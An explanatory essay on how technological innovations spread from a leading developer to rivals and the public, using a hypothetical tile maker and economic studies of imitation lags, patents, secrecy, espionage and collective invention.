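# How innovations spread from a leading developer to competitors and the public

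## What a technological lead is and what spreads from it

A technological lead is how far one developer's best technology is ahead of its nearest rival's. The developer may be a company, a laboratory or a country, and the technology can be anything from a loom to an AI model. The method behind a lead usually reaches competitors eventually and everyone else later, though by different routes and at very different speeds. Economists have studied this process since at least the early 1960s. The most important questions about any lead are how long it lasts and who ends up with the gains.

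### A firm that halves its costs

A hypothetical example illustrates most of the terms. Ten firms make ceramic tiles, and each sells a million boxes a year. Competition has pushed the price down to the cost of production, $10 a box. One firm then finds a way of firing tiles that cuts its cost to $5 a box. Its lead in performance is $5 a box, or a factor of two. Its lead in time is how long the fastest of the other nine firms takes to reach the same cost.

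Until that happens, the market price stays near $10 and the leader keeps the difference. Winter (2006), in *The Logic of Appropriability*, writes the return on each unit of steady output as (P − c)Δt, which is price minus cost, multiplied by the time the innovator can still charge that price. For the tile maker, this comes to $5 million a year. If the research cost $8 million, the leader recovers it with a two-year lead but not with a one-year lead.

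Winter uses the formula to qualify economist Joseph Schumpeter's claim that innovation is hardly conceivable under perfect and "perfectly prompt" competition. Real competitors need time to notice, learn and build, and that delay can be enough reward for the innovator even in a fairly competitive industry.

### Learning to make it and coming to use it

The tile maker's discovery can spread in two ways. The other nine firms may learn the firing process, which is diffusion to rivals, and people may start buying the cheaper tiles, which is adoption. Either can happen without the other. If the leader builds more kilns and cuts its price to $7, builders across the country could lay its tiles while no competitor knows how to make them. All nine competitors could also master the process during a slump, when hardly anyone is buying tiles.

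Gort and Konakayama (1978), in *A Model of Diffusion in the Production of an Innovation*, defined diffusion in production as the growth in the number of firms making a new product. They distinguished it from the more familiar question of how quickly firms start using a new product. In their model, the first phase of a product's history is when its original producers have no competitors. The length of this phase varies greatly, and they thought public policy might affect it more than it affects the rush of entry that follows.

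Researchers do not always distinguish adopting a technology from catching up with its developer. *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (Mansfield, 1961) used "imitation" to mean the spread of a new technique's use from one firm to another, and tested a model of it on twelve innovations in four industries. But a firm can start using a new machine by buying it. A tile maker that orders a ready-built kiln from the leader has adopted the process, but it has caught up only when it can build such a kiln itself.

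The mathematics invites the same confusion. Suppose that N firms could in principle make a product and n of them already do. Each firm that succeeds makes the venture look less risky to those outside, which Gort and Konakayama call the demonstration effect. If α measures the strength of that effect and β is the rate at which producers give up, the number of producers changes at the rate

dn/dt = αn(N − n) − βn.

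If αN is larger than β and there are only a few firms at first, n rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off at N(1 − β/αN). This is the S-shaped curve familiar from studies of adoption. Gort and Konakayama pointed out that the same equation, with users in place of producers, is implied by Zvi Griliches's study of how American farmers took up hybrid corn. An S-curve in the data is therefore not enough to determine whether an innovation was spreading among producers or among users.

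The study's own estimates added a factor specific to production, the experience and goodwill that existing producers had built up. In data on six products, including DDT, television receivers and transistors, the demonstration effect drew firms in, while existing producers' accumulated experience kept firms out. The sample is small because only six of the forty-six product histories had complete enough records.

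### Why ideas are hard to keep

*Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) sorts goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use of it precludes another's, and excludable if its owner can stop others from using it. A kiln is both. The instructions for firing tiles in it are nonrival, because ten factories can follow them at once without limiting one another's use.

Romer gives the example of a design for a computer disk drive that takes 10,000 hours of engineering to produce. With one factory and a hundred workers, the firm makes 100,000 drives a year. With a second factory and another hundred workers, it makes twice as many without repeating the engineering. Whoever has an idea first bears almost all of its cost. If the firm sold drives for only what it costs to make one more, the price would cover the factory and the wages but not the design, so the firm needs some power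 to charge more.

A technological lead comes from excludability, the ability to keep others from using an innovation, which is a matter of degree. Romer treats it as depending on both technology and law. The owner of a computer program, for instance, can rely on encryption or a legal ban on copying. Economists use the term "appropriability regime" for the conditions that determine how well an innovator can keep the profits from an innovation. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of a 1986 paper, Teece gives the formula for Coca-Cola syrup as an example of tight protection and the simplex algorithm, a mathematical procedure for finding the best plan under a set of constraints, as an example of loose protection. Teece considers tight regimes the exception.

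When a developer can't fully exclude others from its research, they benefit without paying for it in full, which is called a knowledge spillover. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) gives reasons to expect spillovers whatever the law provides. Putting information to productive use reveals at least part of it. Staff who change employers take what they know with them. A court can hardly enforce a property right in information when nobody can say exactly where one item ends and a similar one begins.

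Spillovers also occur in research. Arrow imagines that elaborate tests show a certain metal to be resistant to heat, and that a second inventor hears of this and examines chemically related metals. The second inventor is using the first one's discovery, and so is anyone who builds on the second result, but a patent system that collected a fee at every step would have to be unimaginably complex. Even a competitor who never learns the tile maker's method may gain from knowing that $5 tiles are possible, because that shows the search for a way to make them is worth paying for.

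### Arrow's paradox

The tile maker might try to sell its knowledge before it leaks. It offers a competitor the method for $10 million. The competitor cannot judge whether the method is worth that much without knowing what it is. But once the tile maker explains the method, the competitor has it and no longer needs to buy it.

Arrow called this a fundamental paradox in the demand for information. A buyer who cannot inspect information before paying for it may judge its value by what similar information has been worth in the past, so an unusually good idea will tend to sell for too little. Once the information is sold, any buyer can reproduce it at little or no cost and compete with the original owner. Without legal protection, the owner can keep a monopoly only by using the idea privately, and may not be the firm best placed to use it.

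Arrow himself stated that the paradox disappears if the seller can keep enforceable rights over the use of the information after showing it. With a solid patent, the tile maker can explain everything and still charge for its use.

Arrow also saw that once an idea exists and costs nothing to pass on, the best use of it is to let everybody have it free, which helps everyone except the inventor. Nobody who expected that outcome would spend $8 million on research for profit. Appropriability is the share of an innovation's value that the innovator can keep, from none to all of it.

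In the tile industry, a leader with a perfect patent can license all ten million boxes at a royalty of just under $5 each. The price stays at about $10, and the leader gets nearly all of the $50 million saved each year. (This is Arrow's case of a moderate invention. If the saving were so large that even a monopolist would charge less than $10, buyers would gain too.) At the other extreme, competitors copy the invention instantly, the price drops to $5, and buyers get the whole saving.

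Suppose instead that the leader has no patent and all nine rivals match it after two years, and the price then falls to $5. Over ten years, ignoring extra sales and interest, the process saves $410 million. The leader keeps $10 million of that, or about 2 percent, which still covers its $8 million research bill.

In Winter's model, a profit-seeking inventor goes ahead when SV is greater than C, where V is the total benefit, S is the inventor's share and C is the cost of inventing. Even a tiny share of a very large benefit can exceed that cost, so a low share makes inventors less wealthy but doesn't necessarily reduce the rate of invention. Winter is more doubtful that innovation, as distinct from invention, would prosper with such a low share, because bringing an idea into production often requires heavy investment.

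### What a copied idea leaves out

A rival that obtains all of the leader's written instructions may still be unable to make a tile for $5. The instructions give a temperature and a firing time, but the leader's kiln operators have also learned to judge from the look of the clay when to depart from them. This is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing and cannot fully write down. It is hard to transfer unless someone who has it can demonstrate it. Teece contrasts it with codified knowledge, which is easier to send and receive and so more exposed to espionage.

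Romer's distinction helps explain why the difference matters so much. Copying a document costs next to nothing compared with writing it, whereas training a second person costs as much as training the first. A skilled person can also be in only one place at a time. The leader still has its instructions after a rival photographs them, but if the rival hires away the best kiln operator, the leader loses that skill, at least until the operator has trained successors. Staff who move between firms can spread the knowledge that documents fail to convey.

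Besides know-how, a rival needs complementary inputs, which are the plant, suppliers, skills and customers required to use an idea. These do not come with the idea itself. Teece, who calls them complementary assets, separates general-purpose ones from those that depend on the innovation. A firm can make a new running shoe with ordinary equipment, except for the sole moulds. Mazda's rotary engine needed specialised repair shops, which had little use without the engine. If the new firing process works in any kiln, the nine rivals can start as soon as they understand it. If it needs a special kiln from a single foundry with a two-year order book, they will wait two years however good their information is.

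Complementary inputs benefit whoever holds them, who may not be the innovator. EMI, a British electronics and music company, developed the CAT scanner, which Teece describes as the greatest advance in radiology since the discovery of X-rays. EMI introduced the machine in the United States in 1973, lost market leadership within six years, and by the eighth year had left the business to later entrants.

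For the same reason, size can protect a firm that has no legal protection. Winter observes that the relevant complement to an idea that cuts production costs is a lot of production capacity. The tile maker earns $5 million a year from its process when it makes a million boxes, and would earn $30 million if it made six million. An independent inventor with a good idea, a weak patent and no kilns is in a poor position once others can see how the idea works.

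### Measuring how far behind a rival is

The imitation lag is the time between the first developer reaching a capability and a rival reaching the same one. Posner, in *International trade and technical change*, used this lag to explain why advanced countries with very similar economies trade manufactured goods with one another. An innovation in one country can give it a cost advantage until the others reproduce it.

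The lag is the time a rival takes to reach the same result, by any route. A short lag is weak evidence of theft, because the rival may have copied the method, bought it, hired people who knew it or discovered it independently. Independent discovery is less of a coincidence than it may seem. Arrow took the frequency of simultaneous inventions as a sign of how much each new idea owes to earlier information.

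Measurement gets harder when the leader keeps moving. Let the tile maker go on improving while its closest follower works to catch up:

| Cost per box | Leader reaches it | Follower reaches it | Imitation lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | start of year 0 | start of year 2 | 2 years |
| $4.00 | start of year 1 | start of year 4 | 3 years |
| $3.50 | start of year 3 | not yet | unknown |

The follower is $1 a box behind at the start of year 2 and 50 cents behind at the start of year 4, so it has halved the performance gap. But it has fallen further behind in time, because the result it has just matched is three years old, while the earlier one was two years old when matched. Both descriptions are correct, so reporting only one can make the same follower look as if it is catching up or falling back.

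A lead in time can also mean either the age of the leader's result that the follower now matches or the time the follower will take to match what the leader has today. At the start of year 4, the first is three years, which is a matter of record. Nobody can know the second until the follower reaches the leader's cost of $3.50. Using the three years as a forecast assumes that the next step will be about as hard to copy as the last, and that the follower will still have the staff, the kilns and the money to try.

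Finished lags are a biased sample for such a forecast because an advance enters the record only after someone has matched it. If the follower never gets below $4, the record will still contain only two lags, one of two years and one of three.

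## How quickly rivals learn and copy

To match a leader, a rival has to find out what the leader has done and then reproduce it. Economists studied both steps in the 1980s, mostly by asking American manufacturers. They found that competitors usually knew how a new product worked within about a year of its introduction. Developing their own version took longer than that, and on average cost about two-thirds as much as developing the original.

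### How the information gets out

Competitors can learn about an invention from its patent, which gives the owner a temporary legal monopoly in return for a published description. To avoid this disclosure, firms sometimes choose not to patent a manufacturing process, as Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) noted in their survey of 650 respondents across 130 lines of business.

Competitors can also buy a product and take it apart to learn how it works, which is called reverse engineering. Processes are easier to hide. The memory-chip maker Micron, for example, has patented a memory cell that it sells and a heating and cooling apparatus that it uses to make chips. A competitor can buy and examine the memory cell, but the apparatus stays in Micron's factory. Levin and colleagues add that firms have every reason to advertise a new product, so they may not want to keep it secret.

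Reverse engineering takes time and money, though. Baumol (1991), in *Growth, the Market and Dissemination of Technology*, says the same of industrial espionage, because spies tend to bring back incomplete information that takes a firm considerable time to turn into something it can sell.

A rival can learn what a stolen document leaves out by hiring the people who did the work. Since at least the Middle Ages, governments and guilds have tried to keep their technology at home, mainly by forbidding skilled workers to emigrate. Baumol judges that these bans failed almost completely. In the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, Englishmen took the steam engine, the railway and new ways of making iron to Europe and North America, often as their own business ventures.

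Rivals also learn about each other through shared suppliers and customers. A foundry that builds kilns for several tile makers can see what each orders. A builder haggling with one tile maker may well mention what another has offered.

Some firms willingly share technical knowledge with their competitors. Baumol describes Eric von Hippel's research on American steel minimills, which make steel in electric furnaces. Most of the minimills regularly exchanged technical information, even with direct competitors. They answered one another's questions and trained one another's staff without charge, expecting the favour to be returned.

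In some industries, rivals share inventions by contract. In at least one, according to Baumol, every major firm had an agreement with every other major firm to share patents, including those they expected to obtain over the next several years. The firm with the less valuable patents paid the other the difference in value. A firm that hid an invention would make its collection look less valuable and so get worse terms.

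These exchanges mostly help firms that are already strong. In semiconductors, it was difficult to operate legally without access to many other firms' patents, and established firms rarely licensed a newcomer until it had won a significant market position. Levin and colleagues explain that a prudent newcomer would therefore build up its own patents to bargain with.

A rival can also gain just from learning that something is possible, as with the $5 tiles. A firm that hears only that a competitor has put money into a project still learns that the competitor's engineers think it can be done.

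### A year or so to find out

In 1985, Mansfield published the first systematic data on how fast information about firms' innovations reached their rivals, drawn from 100 American firms. Rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop something new within 12 to 18 months. They generally had detailed information about what a new product or process was and how it worked within about a year.

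Firms often take longer than 18 months to develop a product, so their rivals may know about it well before it goes on sale. If development takes three years, a typical competitor will have at least 18 months' warning.

Details of new processes took longer to leak than details of new products. Davison (2022), in *Knowledge Spillovers of Products and Processes*, gives the medians from the 1985 study as 6 to 12 months for a product and 12 to 18 months for a process. Mansfield, in *Microeconomic Policy and Technological Change*, recalls that R. C. O. Matthews had expected innovators to keep less of the value of a new process than of a new product. But Richard Nelson, Merton Peck and Edward Kalachek had stressed that firms can often keep a process secret, and the medians fit their view better.

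Surveys like this depend on managers' judgement of when a competitor learned something, which they can rarely observe directly. Even if the average is about a year, firms may have kept a few secrets for decades.

Other researchers' estimates of the delay went no higher than about two and a half years. Baumol drew a bolder conclusion from the figures, arguing that firms must often share information willingly because it spreads too fast to depend mainly on espionage and reverse engineering. The minimills show that some firms do. But suppliers and engineers who change jobs can also pass on information quickly without the firm's consent, so speed alone is weak evidence that the firm wanted to share it.

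### Following the trail through patents

Patents let researchers study learning without relying on managers' memories. A patent cites earlier patents, much as an academic paper cites earlier papers. When one firm's patent cites another's, researchers can take the citation as a sign that knowledge passed between the firms. Adam Jaffe, Manuel Trajtenberg and Rebecca Henderson used citations this way in 1993, and many economists have done so since.

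Davison studied more than a million patents granted to publicly traded American manufacturers between 1980 and 2015. He classified the claims of about 14,000 of them by hand as products or processes, and used machine learning to classify the rest. After controlling for differences between firms and between years, he found that product patents received about 19 percent more citations than process patents. Other firms also cited product patents sooner.

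Davison checked the result by tracking unusual word combinations that first appeared in one patent and later in others. For example, "virus hiv-2" appeared in 403 patents after the first. By this measure too, inventors reused more from product patents, but the evidence that they did so sooner was weaker.

Citations make the spread of knowledge look much slower than the 1985 survey did. In Davison's data, it took an average of five years for another firm to cite a patent, and around half of the patents were never cited by another firm. But a citation comes late, because someone at the second firm must first learn about the invention, invent something further and apply for a patent on it. A competitor that only copies may have nothing new to patent, and so may leave no citation.

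Many patent citations also don't reflect any learning. Davison reports a survey in which Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Michael Fogarty asked inventors about the patents their own patents cited. Only 38 percent had learned about the cited invention before or while working on theirs. About a third learned of it afterwards, and the rest had not heard of it before the survey.

Part of the explanation is that patent examiners add citations. They supplied 40 percent of those in American patents granted from 2001 to 2003. Researchers can't simply discard these, because applicants sometimes deliberately leave out an earlier patent they know about. By one estimate, examiners added 20 percent of the citations in the sample studied after applicants had strategically withheld them.

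Even when a firm did learn from a patent it cites, that learning may not be a spillover. Evgenii Fadeev found that most later citations to highly cited patents come from a single outside firm, a far higher concentration than chance would produce. He takes this as a sign that the patent owner deliberately shared its knowledge with that firm, as the minimills did with one another.

The biggest gap in patent citation data is innovation that is never patented. In *Idea Diffusion and Property Rights*, Jovanovic and Wang (2025) start from evidence that most innovations are neither patented nor effectively protected by patents. For example, when an experienced kiln operator moves to a competitor, the competitor gains the operator's feel for the clay, but no citation records it. Citations are therefore better for comparing kinds of patented inventions than for estimating how long a leader can expect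 to stay ahead.

### What it takes to copy

A rival that knows how a product works still has to bring its own version to market. In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Mansfield describes the first attempt to measure this remaining work, which he published with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner in 1981. They gathered data on 48 new products from firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries in the northeastern United States.

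The researchers counted all the costs of developing and introducing the imitation, from applied research and prototypes to factory equipment and the first marketing. If the original had a patent, they included the cost of inventing a way around it. They measured imitation time from the start of the imitator's research to the day its product went on sale. They measured the innovator's costs and time the same way.

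Across 48 products, imitation cost on average about 65 percent as much as the original innovation and took about 70 percent as long. The figures for 34 of the products came from actual imitations. Nobody had yet copied the other 14, so the innovating firms supplied estimates.

Imitation time in this study is different from the imitation lag, because it starts when the rival begins work. Suppose that a company spends $10 million and four years bringing a new pump to market. At the average ratios, a rival would need $6.5 million and 2.8 years. How far behind it finishes depends on when it starts:

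| When the rival starts | When its pump goes on sale | Imitation lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years into the leader's project | year 4.3 | 0.3 years |
| the day the leader's pump goes on sale | year 6.8 | 2.8 years |
| a year after the leader's pump goes on sale | year 7.8 | 3.8 years |

The early starter would probably need more than 2.8 years, since it would have no finished pump to take apart. Still, the table shows why news of a development decision matters. A rival that hears about a project early, and believes in it, can do much of its own work before the leader finishes.

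The ratios varied widely around these averages. For about half of the 48 products, the cost ratio was either below 40 percent or above 90 percent. For about half, the time ratio was either below 40 percent or above 100 percent, so some imitators took longer than the innovator had. Products that were expensive to copy also tended to be slow to copy.

About one product in seven cost at least as much to imitate as to invent, though the imitations were no better than the originals. Mansfield explains that in many of these cases the innovator had specialised experience with related products and processes that its rivals lacked and no patent disclosed. A photographed set of instructions leaves out this tacit knowledge too. Mansfield also mentions a different kind of difficulty with Du Pont's nylon, which would have been extremely hard for anyone to imitate legally.

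Patents did less to stop copying than people often assume. Competitors imitated 60 percent of the successful patented products in the sample within four years of their introduction. Firms estimated that a patent raised the cost of imitation by a median of 11 percent. They believed that patents delayed the first imitator by less than a few months for about half of the innovations, and by four years or more for about 15 percent.

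Patents raised the cost of imitation most for drugs, by a median of about 30 percent, compared with about 10 percent in chemicals and 7 percent in electronics and machinery. Mansfield notes that without a patent, a competitor could often find out what was in a new drug and start making it quickly and fairly cheaply. Drug patents are also easier to enforce than most. Levin and colleagues point out that it is easy to tell whether two molecules are identical, but much harder to decide whether parts of two complicated machines do the same work in substantially the same way.

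Patenting two of the unpatented products would have made them cheaper and faster to copy, because the owner would have had to disclose some of the essential information it was keeping secret.

How quickly a rival can copy an innovation also depends on its own abilities. Mansfield reports that countries which spend heavily on research in an industry tend to start making its new products sooner, even when the invention comes from elsewhere. Their researchers can judge what others have done and adapt it. A leak that greatly helps one rival may therefore be of almost no use to another. The biggest threat to a leader's head start comes from the few competitors that were already working on something similar.

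Mansfield and his colleagues found that, among products on the market for at least four years, those with lower relative imitation costs were more likely to have drawn an imitator in that time. Firms nevertheless kept introducing products that others could copy for two-thirds of the innovator's cost or less. Some counted on a well-known brand to keep competitors out, but more often firms expected to profit even if imitators appeared within a few years. This profit is the return on lead time in Winter's formula. Jovanovic and Wang likewise assume that innovators rely on lead time to recover their investment when legal protection is ineffective.

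### Has copying become faster?

Competitors seem to have entered new product markets increasingly quickly over most of the twentieth century. In *First-mover advantage and the speed of competitive entry, 1887-1986*, Agarwal and Gort (2001) studied 46 major product innovations in the United States. They measured the time between a product's commercial introduction and the point at which competitors began to enter, the same early phase that Gort and Konakayama had modelled. This time averaged almost 33 years around the turn of the twentieth century, but 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986.

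Agarwal and Gort attribute most of the change to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, which reduced the cost advantage of being first. Growing markets also contributed. A firm that introduced a product in 1900 might have had it to itself for decades partly because too few people bought it to attract competitors.

Technology also began to cross borders sooner. Mansfield reports that about 27 percent of the technologies American multinationals transferred to subsidiaries in developed countries between 1960 and 1968 were less than five years old, compared with about 75 percent between 1969 and 1978. A subsidiary's technology can then reach rivals through engineers who leave and suppliers who also serve other companies.

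The fall from 33 years to 3.4 is so large that its direction is hard to doubt, but its exact size is less certain. The 46 products are spread over a century, which leaves few for each period, and a list of major innovations is likely to over-represent products that competitors eventually found worth making. The list also ends in 1986.

Based on later productivity research, some economists think that diffusion has slowed since about 2000. Dan Andrews, Chiara Criscuolo and Peter Gal found a widening productivity gap between the world's leading firms and the rest, and suggested that the leaders' methods were no longer spreading as they once had. Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates have argued that slower diffusion from leaders to followers helps explain why American business has become less dynamic. James Bessen attributes much of the slowdown to large firms' proprietary software, which smaller competitors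 can't easily buy or build.

A widening productivity gap is only indirect evidence of slower copying, because the gap can also widen when the leader improves faster. Suppose a leading tile maker cuts its costs by $1 a box every year and its rivals match each cut two years later. The gap is $2 a box. If the leader starts cutting costs by $2 a year, the gap grows to $4, even though its rivals still take two years to copy each cut. Productivity figures based on revenue can also rise because a leader has found a way to charge more.

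Bessen's explanation also suggests that rivals may still learn what the leader does but no longer have the means to copy it. A competitor may understand what a retailer's stock-control software does but lack the programmers and sales data to build its own. Information could then leak as fast as it did in 1985 while copying takes longer.

The slowdown could also be real for most firms but make little difference to how long a leader stays ahead. Agarwal and Gort timed the arrival of the first competitors, whereas the productivity studies compare the leaders with all other firms. If one strong rival catches up in three years and a hundred weaker firms never do, the average firm falls further behind even though the leader has lost its lead.

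## What secrecy can protect and what it costs

By the 1990s, American manufacturers rated secrecy as highly as any other way of protecting their innovations, even though competitors usually find out how a new product works within about a year. Secrecy has drawbacks for the firms that practise it and for others who could have built on what they hide. In some industries, inventors have benefited from telling competitors what they knew.

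### What firms rely on

The best evidence on what firms do to protect innovations comes from two surveys of American research managers. In the Yale survey of 1983, Levin and colleagues asked managers at publicly traded firms how well each means of protection worked in their line of business, from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, reported the Carnegie Mellon survey of 1994, which drew replies from 1,478 industrial laboratories. It asked for the percentage of a laboratory's recent innovations that each means had effectively protected. The averages were:

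| Means of protection | Yale: products | Yale: processes | Carnegie Mellon: products | Carnegie Mellon: processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 5.4 | 5.1 | 53% | 38% |
| Secrecy | 3.6 | 4.3 | 51% | 51% |
| Patents (to prevent copying) | 4.3 | 3.5 | 35% | 23% |
| Sales and service | 5.6 | 4.6 | 43% | 31% |
| Manufacturing capability | not asked | not asked | 46% | 43% |

Patents did poorly in both surveys. Among the 18 industries with the most respondents in the Yale survey, drugs was the only one where a majority considered product patents better than every other means of protection. Even drug companies combined methods. In 1994, they rated patents and lead time each effective for 50 percent of their new products, and secrecy for 54 percent.

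Secrecy's ranking changed most between the 1983 and 1994 surveys. To compare them fairly, Cohen and colleagues dropped smaller firms from their sample and looked at 33 industries that both surveys covered. Secrecy was among the top two ways of protecting products in none of these industries in 1983 and in 24 of them in 1994. For processes, the number of industries rose from 12 to 31.

Cohen and colleagues did not know what had caused the change. Differences between the two surveys' questions probably don't fully explain it, because a 1995 National Science Foundation pilot survey of 236 firms used a scale like Yale's and still found secrecy just behind lead time. Cohen and colleagues suggest that stronger competition may have pushed firms to protect themselves more, and that a firm can tighten secrecy more quickly than it can build a lead or a factory. A communications equipment manufacturer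 also told them that "one advantage of secrecy is it is cheap."

The percentages count innovations without weighting them by value. If a firm has ten innovations and a patent protects only one, the figure for patents is 10 percent, even if that one earns nearly all the money. The figures also add up to far more than 100 percent because firms often protect the same innovation in several ways. A firm may keep a product secret until launch and then rely on its head start. Chemical firms sometimes patent some elements of an innovation and keep the rest secret. The surveys therefore cannot show how much a firm would lose if it gave up secrecy.

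### Why processes are different

Rivals can't buy a process and take it apart as they can a product, so secrecy should protect processes better. In the Yale survey, secrecy did score higher for processes. In the Carnegie Mellon survey, however, it protected the same share of products and processes, and it ranked first for processes because the other means of protection worked less well for processes than for products.

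The owner of a process patent may never discover that a rival is using the process, because the copying happens inside the rival's factory. A chemical company researcher told Cohen and colleagues that the firm would hesitate to patent a process that was difficult to police. Being first also seems to matter less for processes than for products, perhaps because customers notice who first sold a new product but rarely who first found a cheaper way to make an old one.

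### What a description leaves out

Some knowledge is hard to copy even when nobody is hiding it. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure. Researchers had published papers on the design, but Collins found no laboratory that had built a working laser from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had built one. Advice from people who had not built one was not enough.

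Early makers of power looms had the same difficulty. Bessen and Nuvolari's *Diffusing new technology without dissipating rents* describes how William Gilmour, a mechanic from Scotland, built the loom that eventually dominated the American cotton industry. He couldn't get it to work until a weaver with experience of English looms showed him how.

Customers paid for this kind of help. Between 1817 and 1823, the Boston Manufacturing Company, which had patented an earlier loom, sold patent licences. It also sold a few packages that included its technical know-how and unpatented technology. The packages earned three times as much as the patent licences alone.

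Tacit knowledge therefore delays rivals until they find someone to teach them, even when the leader has published everything or a spy has copied it.

### What East German spies achieved

East Germany's large-scale espionage offers evidence on whether a country benefits from stealing documents that leave out so much. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used records of the information that East German informants in the West supplied between 1970 and 1989. They compared the flow of information relevant to each industrial sector with the gap between West and East Germany in total factor productivity, the output produced from a given amount of labour and capital.

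The stolen information significantly narrowed the productivity gap between East and West Germany. Without it, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been an estimated 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. For instance, if East German productivity was half the West German level, it would have been about 43 percent of that level without the spying.

A relatively small number of high-quality pieces of information produced most of this benefit. The gains were particularly large in sectors where East Germany was already closer to the West German technological frontier. This fits Mansfield's evidence that countries that do more of their own research start making other countries' inventions sooner.

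It is hard to establish from history how much a follower gains by spying. East German planners may have sent spies after technologies in sectors they were already building up, which would make the spying look more productive than it was. The spying also didn't come close to eliminating the gap with the leader. A follower that depends on stolen methods can only get what the leader already has, and the leader may have moved on by the time the follower puts those methods to use.

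The benefit is concentrated in a few items, which suggests that closely protecting a small number of critical secrets could prevent much of the damage without hiding everything else from people who would put it to good use.

### What compulsory secrecy cost

The United States has used much broader secrecy. According to VoxEU's *The manifold impacts of compulsory invention secrecy*, the US Patent and Trademark Office can order inventors to keep an invention secret if disclosing it might endanger national security. It also stops examining the application, so the inventor cannot get a patent. In ordinary times, the office issues tens to hundreds of these orders a year.

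During the Second World War, the US Patent Office issued more than 11,000 orders to keep inventions secret, then lifted them en masse when the war ended. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) examines the effects. Firms that had received orders shifted their patenting away from the affected fields until at least 1960. The orders also restricted commercial use of the inventions and held back later inventions that would have built on them.

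An inventor with no patent and no right to describe the invention will struggle to find investors or customers. Other inventors can't improve on an invention they don't know about. In Arrow's example of the heat-resistant metal, a secrecy order on the first discovery would have left the second inventor with no reason to examine related metals.

The mass release also helps researchers estimate the effect of longer secrecy. An application filed in 1940 could remain secret for about five years, but one filed in 1945 for only a few months. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), published by an American technology policy institute, reports from an earlier version of the study that secret patents filed in 1945 received 15 percent more citations from later patents than those filed in 1940. This suggests that longer secrecy reduced later use, provided that the inventions of the two years were otherwise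 equally worth citing.

The shift in patenting is harder to interpret. A firm that stopped applying for patents in a field might have stopped doing research there, or might have continued and kept the results to itself to avoid another secrecy order. If it continued, the public would still lose the published descriptions, but the firm's inventive work would have fallen less than its patenting did.

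Gross also found that the policy appears to have kept sensitive technology out of public view. Keeping it from foreign intelligence services is harder, as the Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project showed. A government at war may reasonably accept slower invention at home to keep technology from an enemy. But the shift in patenting persisted after the government lifted the orders.

### Why some inventors tell their competitors

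The steel minimills that trained one another's staff were following an old practice. In 1983, the economic historian Robert Allen described how nineteenth-century ironmakers in the Cleveland district of north-east England shared technical knowledge, including how well their blast furnaces performed. He called this collective invention and speculated that it was probably the most important source of inventions in that century.

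Alessandro Nuvolari documented a similar practice in Cornwall, where mines used steam engines to pump out water. Coal was expensive there, so mine owners cared about fuel efficiency. James Watt's patent on the steam engine was so broad, and his firm enforced it so tightly, that efficiency stagnated. After the patent expired in 1800, Cornish engineers mostly chose not to patent their own improvements. From 1811, they could compare the performance of different engines in a publication called *Lean's Engine Reporter*.

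Inventors who share can expect help in return, and engineers gained a reputation by sharing. But in most economic models, these benefits would have to be enormous to make up for the profit the inventor loses once competitors copy the innovation and the price falls. Bessen and Nuvolari argue that inventors need not lose this profit while an older technology still supplies much of the market.

The tile industry can illustrate their model. Suppose that the old kilns cost $8 a box to run and another $2 a box in capital. The price is $10, and the industry sells ten million boxes a year. A new type of kiln costs only $3 a box to run, plus the same $2 in capital. If anyone could build one, the price would drop to $5. But few people know how to build and operate the new kilns, so the only two firms that have them, A and B, can each make just a million boxes a year.

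The extra two million boxes push the price down to $9. The owners of the old kilns can't recover what they spent on them. They keep producing because $9 covers their running costs, although it leaves less than a normal return on their investment. A and B have total costs of $5 a box, so each earns $4 million a year above a normal return.

A then finds a better way to stack tiles in the new kilns, which saves another $1 a box and raises its profit to $5 million. If A tells B about the method, B also earns $5 million, and A's profit doesn't change. B is already making all the tiles it can, so it can't use its lower costs to take A's customers or reduce the price.

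In the model's terms, A's profit on each box is

P − c₂ − r,

where P is the price, c₂ is A's running cost after the improvement and r is the capital cost. B's costs do not appear in the formula. If B later tells A about an improvement that saves 50 cents a box, A gains $500,000 a year from having shared.

A could patent the method instead and charge B to use it. B would save $1 million a year, so if they split the saving equally, A would receive $500,000 a year. That may not be worth the trouble of negotiating, especially if both firms expect to make a long series of small improvements.

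Once anyone can build the new kilns, the old ones close, the price falls to $5 and people buy 20 million boxes a year. If A keeps the stacking method to itself and can expand enough to supply the whole market, it can charge just under $5 and earn almost $20 million a year. If it shares the method with everyone, the price falls to $4 and the extra profit disappears. It is now well worth it for A to hide or patent the method, which it could safely share before.

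The American cotton industry followed this pattern fairly closely. The Boston Manufacturing Company charged a single fee of $15 for a licence to use its patented loom, but earned more than $200 a year from a loom it used to make cloth itself. The company soon gave up most of its licensing and used its machine shop to equip its own mills and those of closely related firms. After 1821, its chief mechanic stopped patenting his inventions, and other mills rapidly adopted them.

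Progress was fast during these years of sharing. By 1835, weaving a yard of coarse cloth took about 8 minutes of labour on a power loom and about 40 minutes on a handloom. Power looms had completely replaced handlooms and British imports of coarse cloth by then. Mills later shared their designs less freely, and inventors patented all the significant advances of the 1840s and 1850s.

American producers of Bessemer steel, a cheap steel made by blowing air through molten iron, shared their knowledge through a patent pool set up in 1866. Each firm that bought a licence could send two people to train at a plant in Troy, New York, and had to open its own plant to the pool. In 1877, the year American Bessemer steel first accounted for more than half of the country's rails, the existing mills formed a new pool and restricted its patents to themselves.

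Cornish mine owners had a different reason not to fear one another. In the 1860s, their mines supplied only about a tenth of the world market, so a more efficient engine at one mine had little effect on the price its neighbour received. A rival also couldn't use a better engine to dig up the neighbour's ore.

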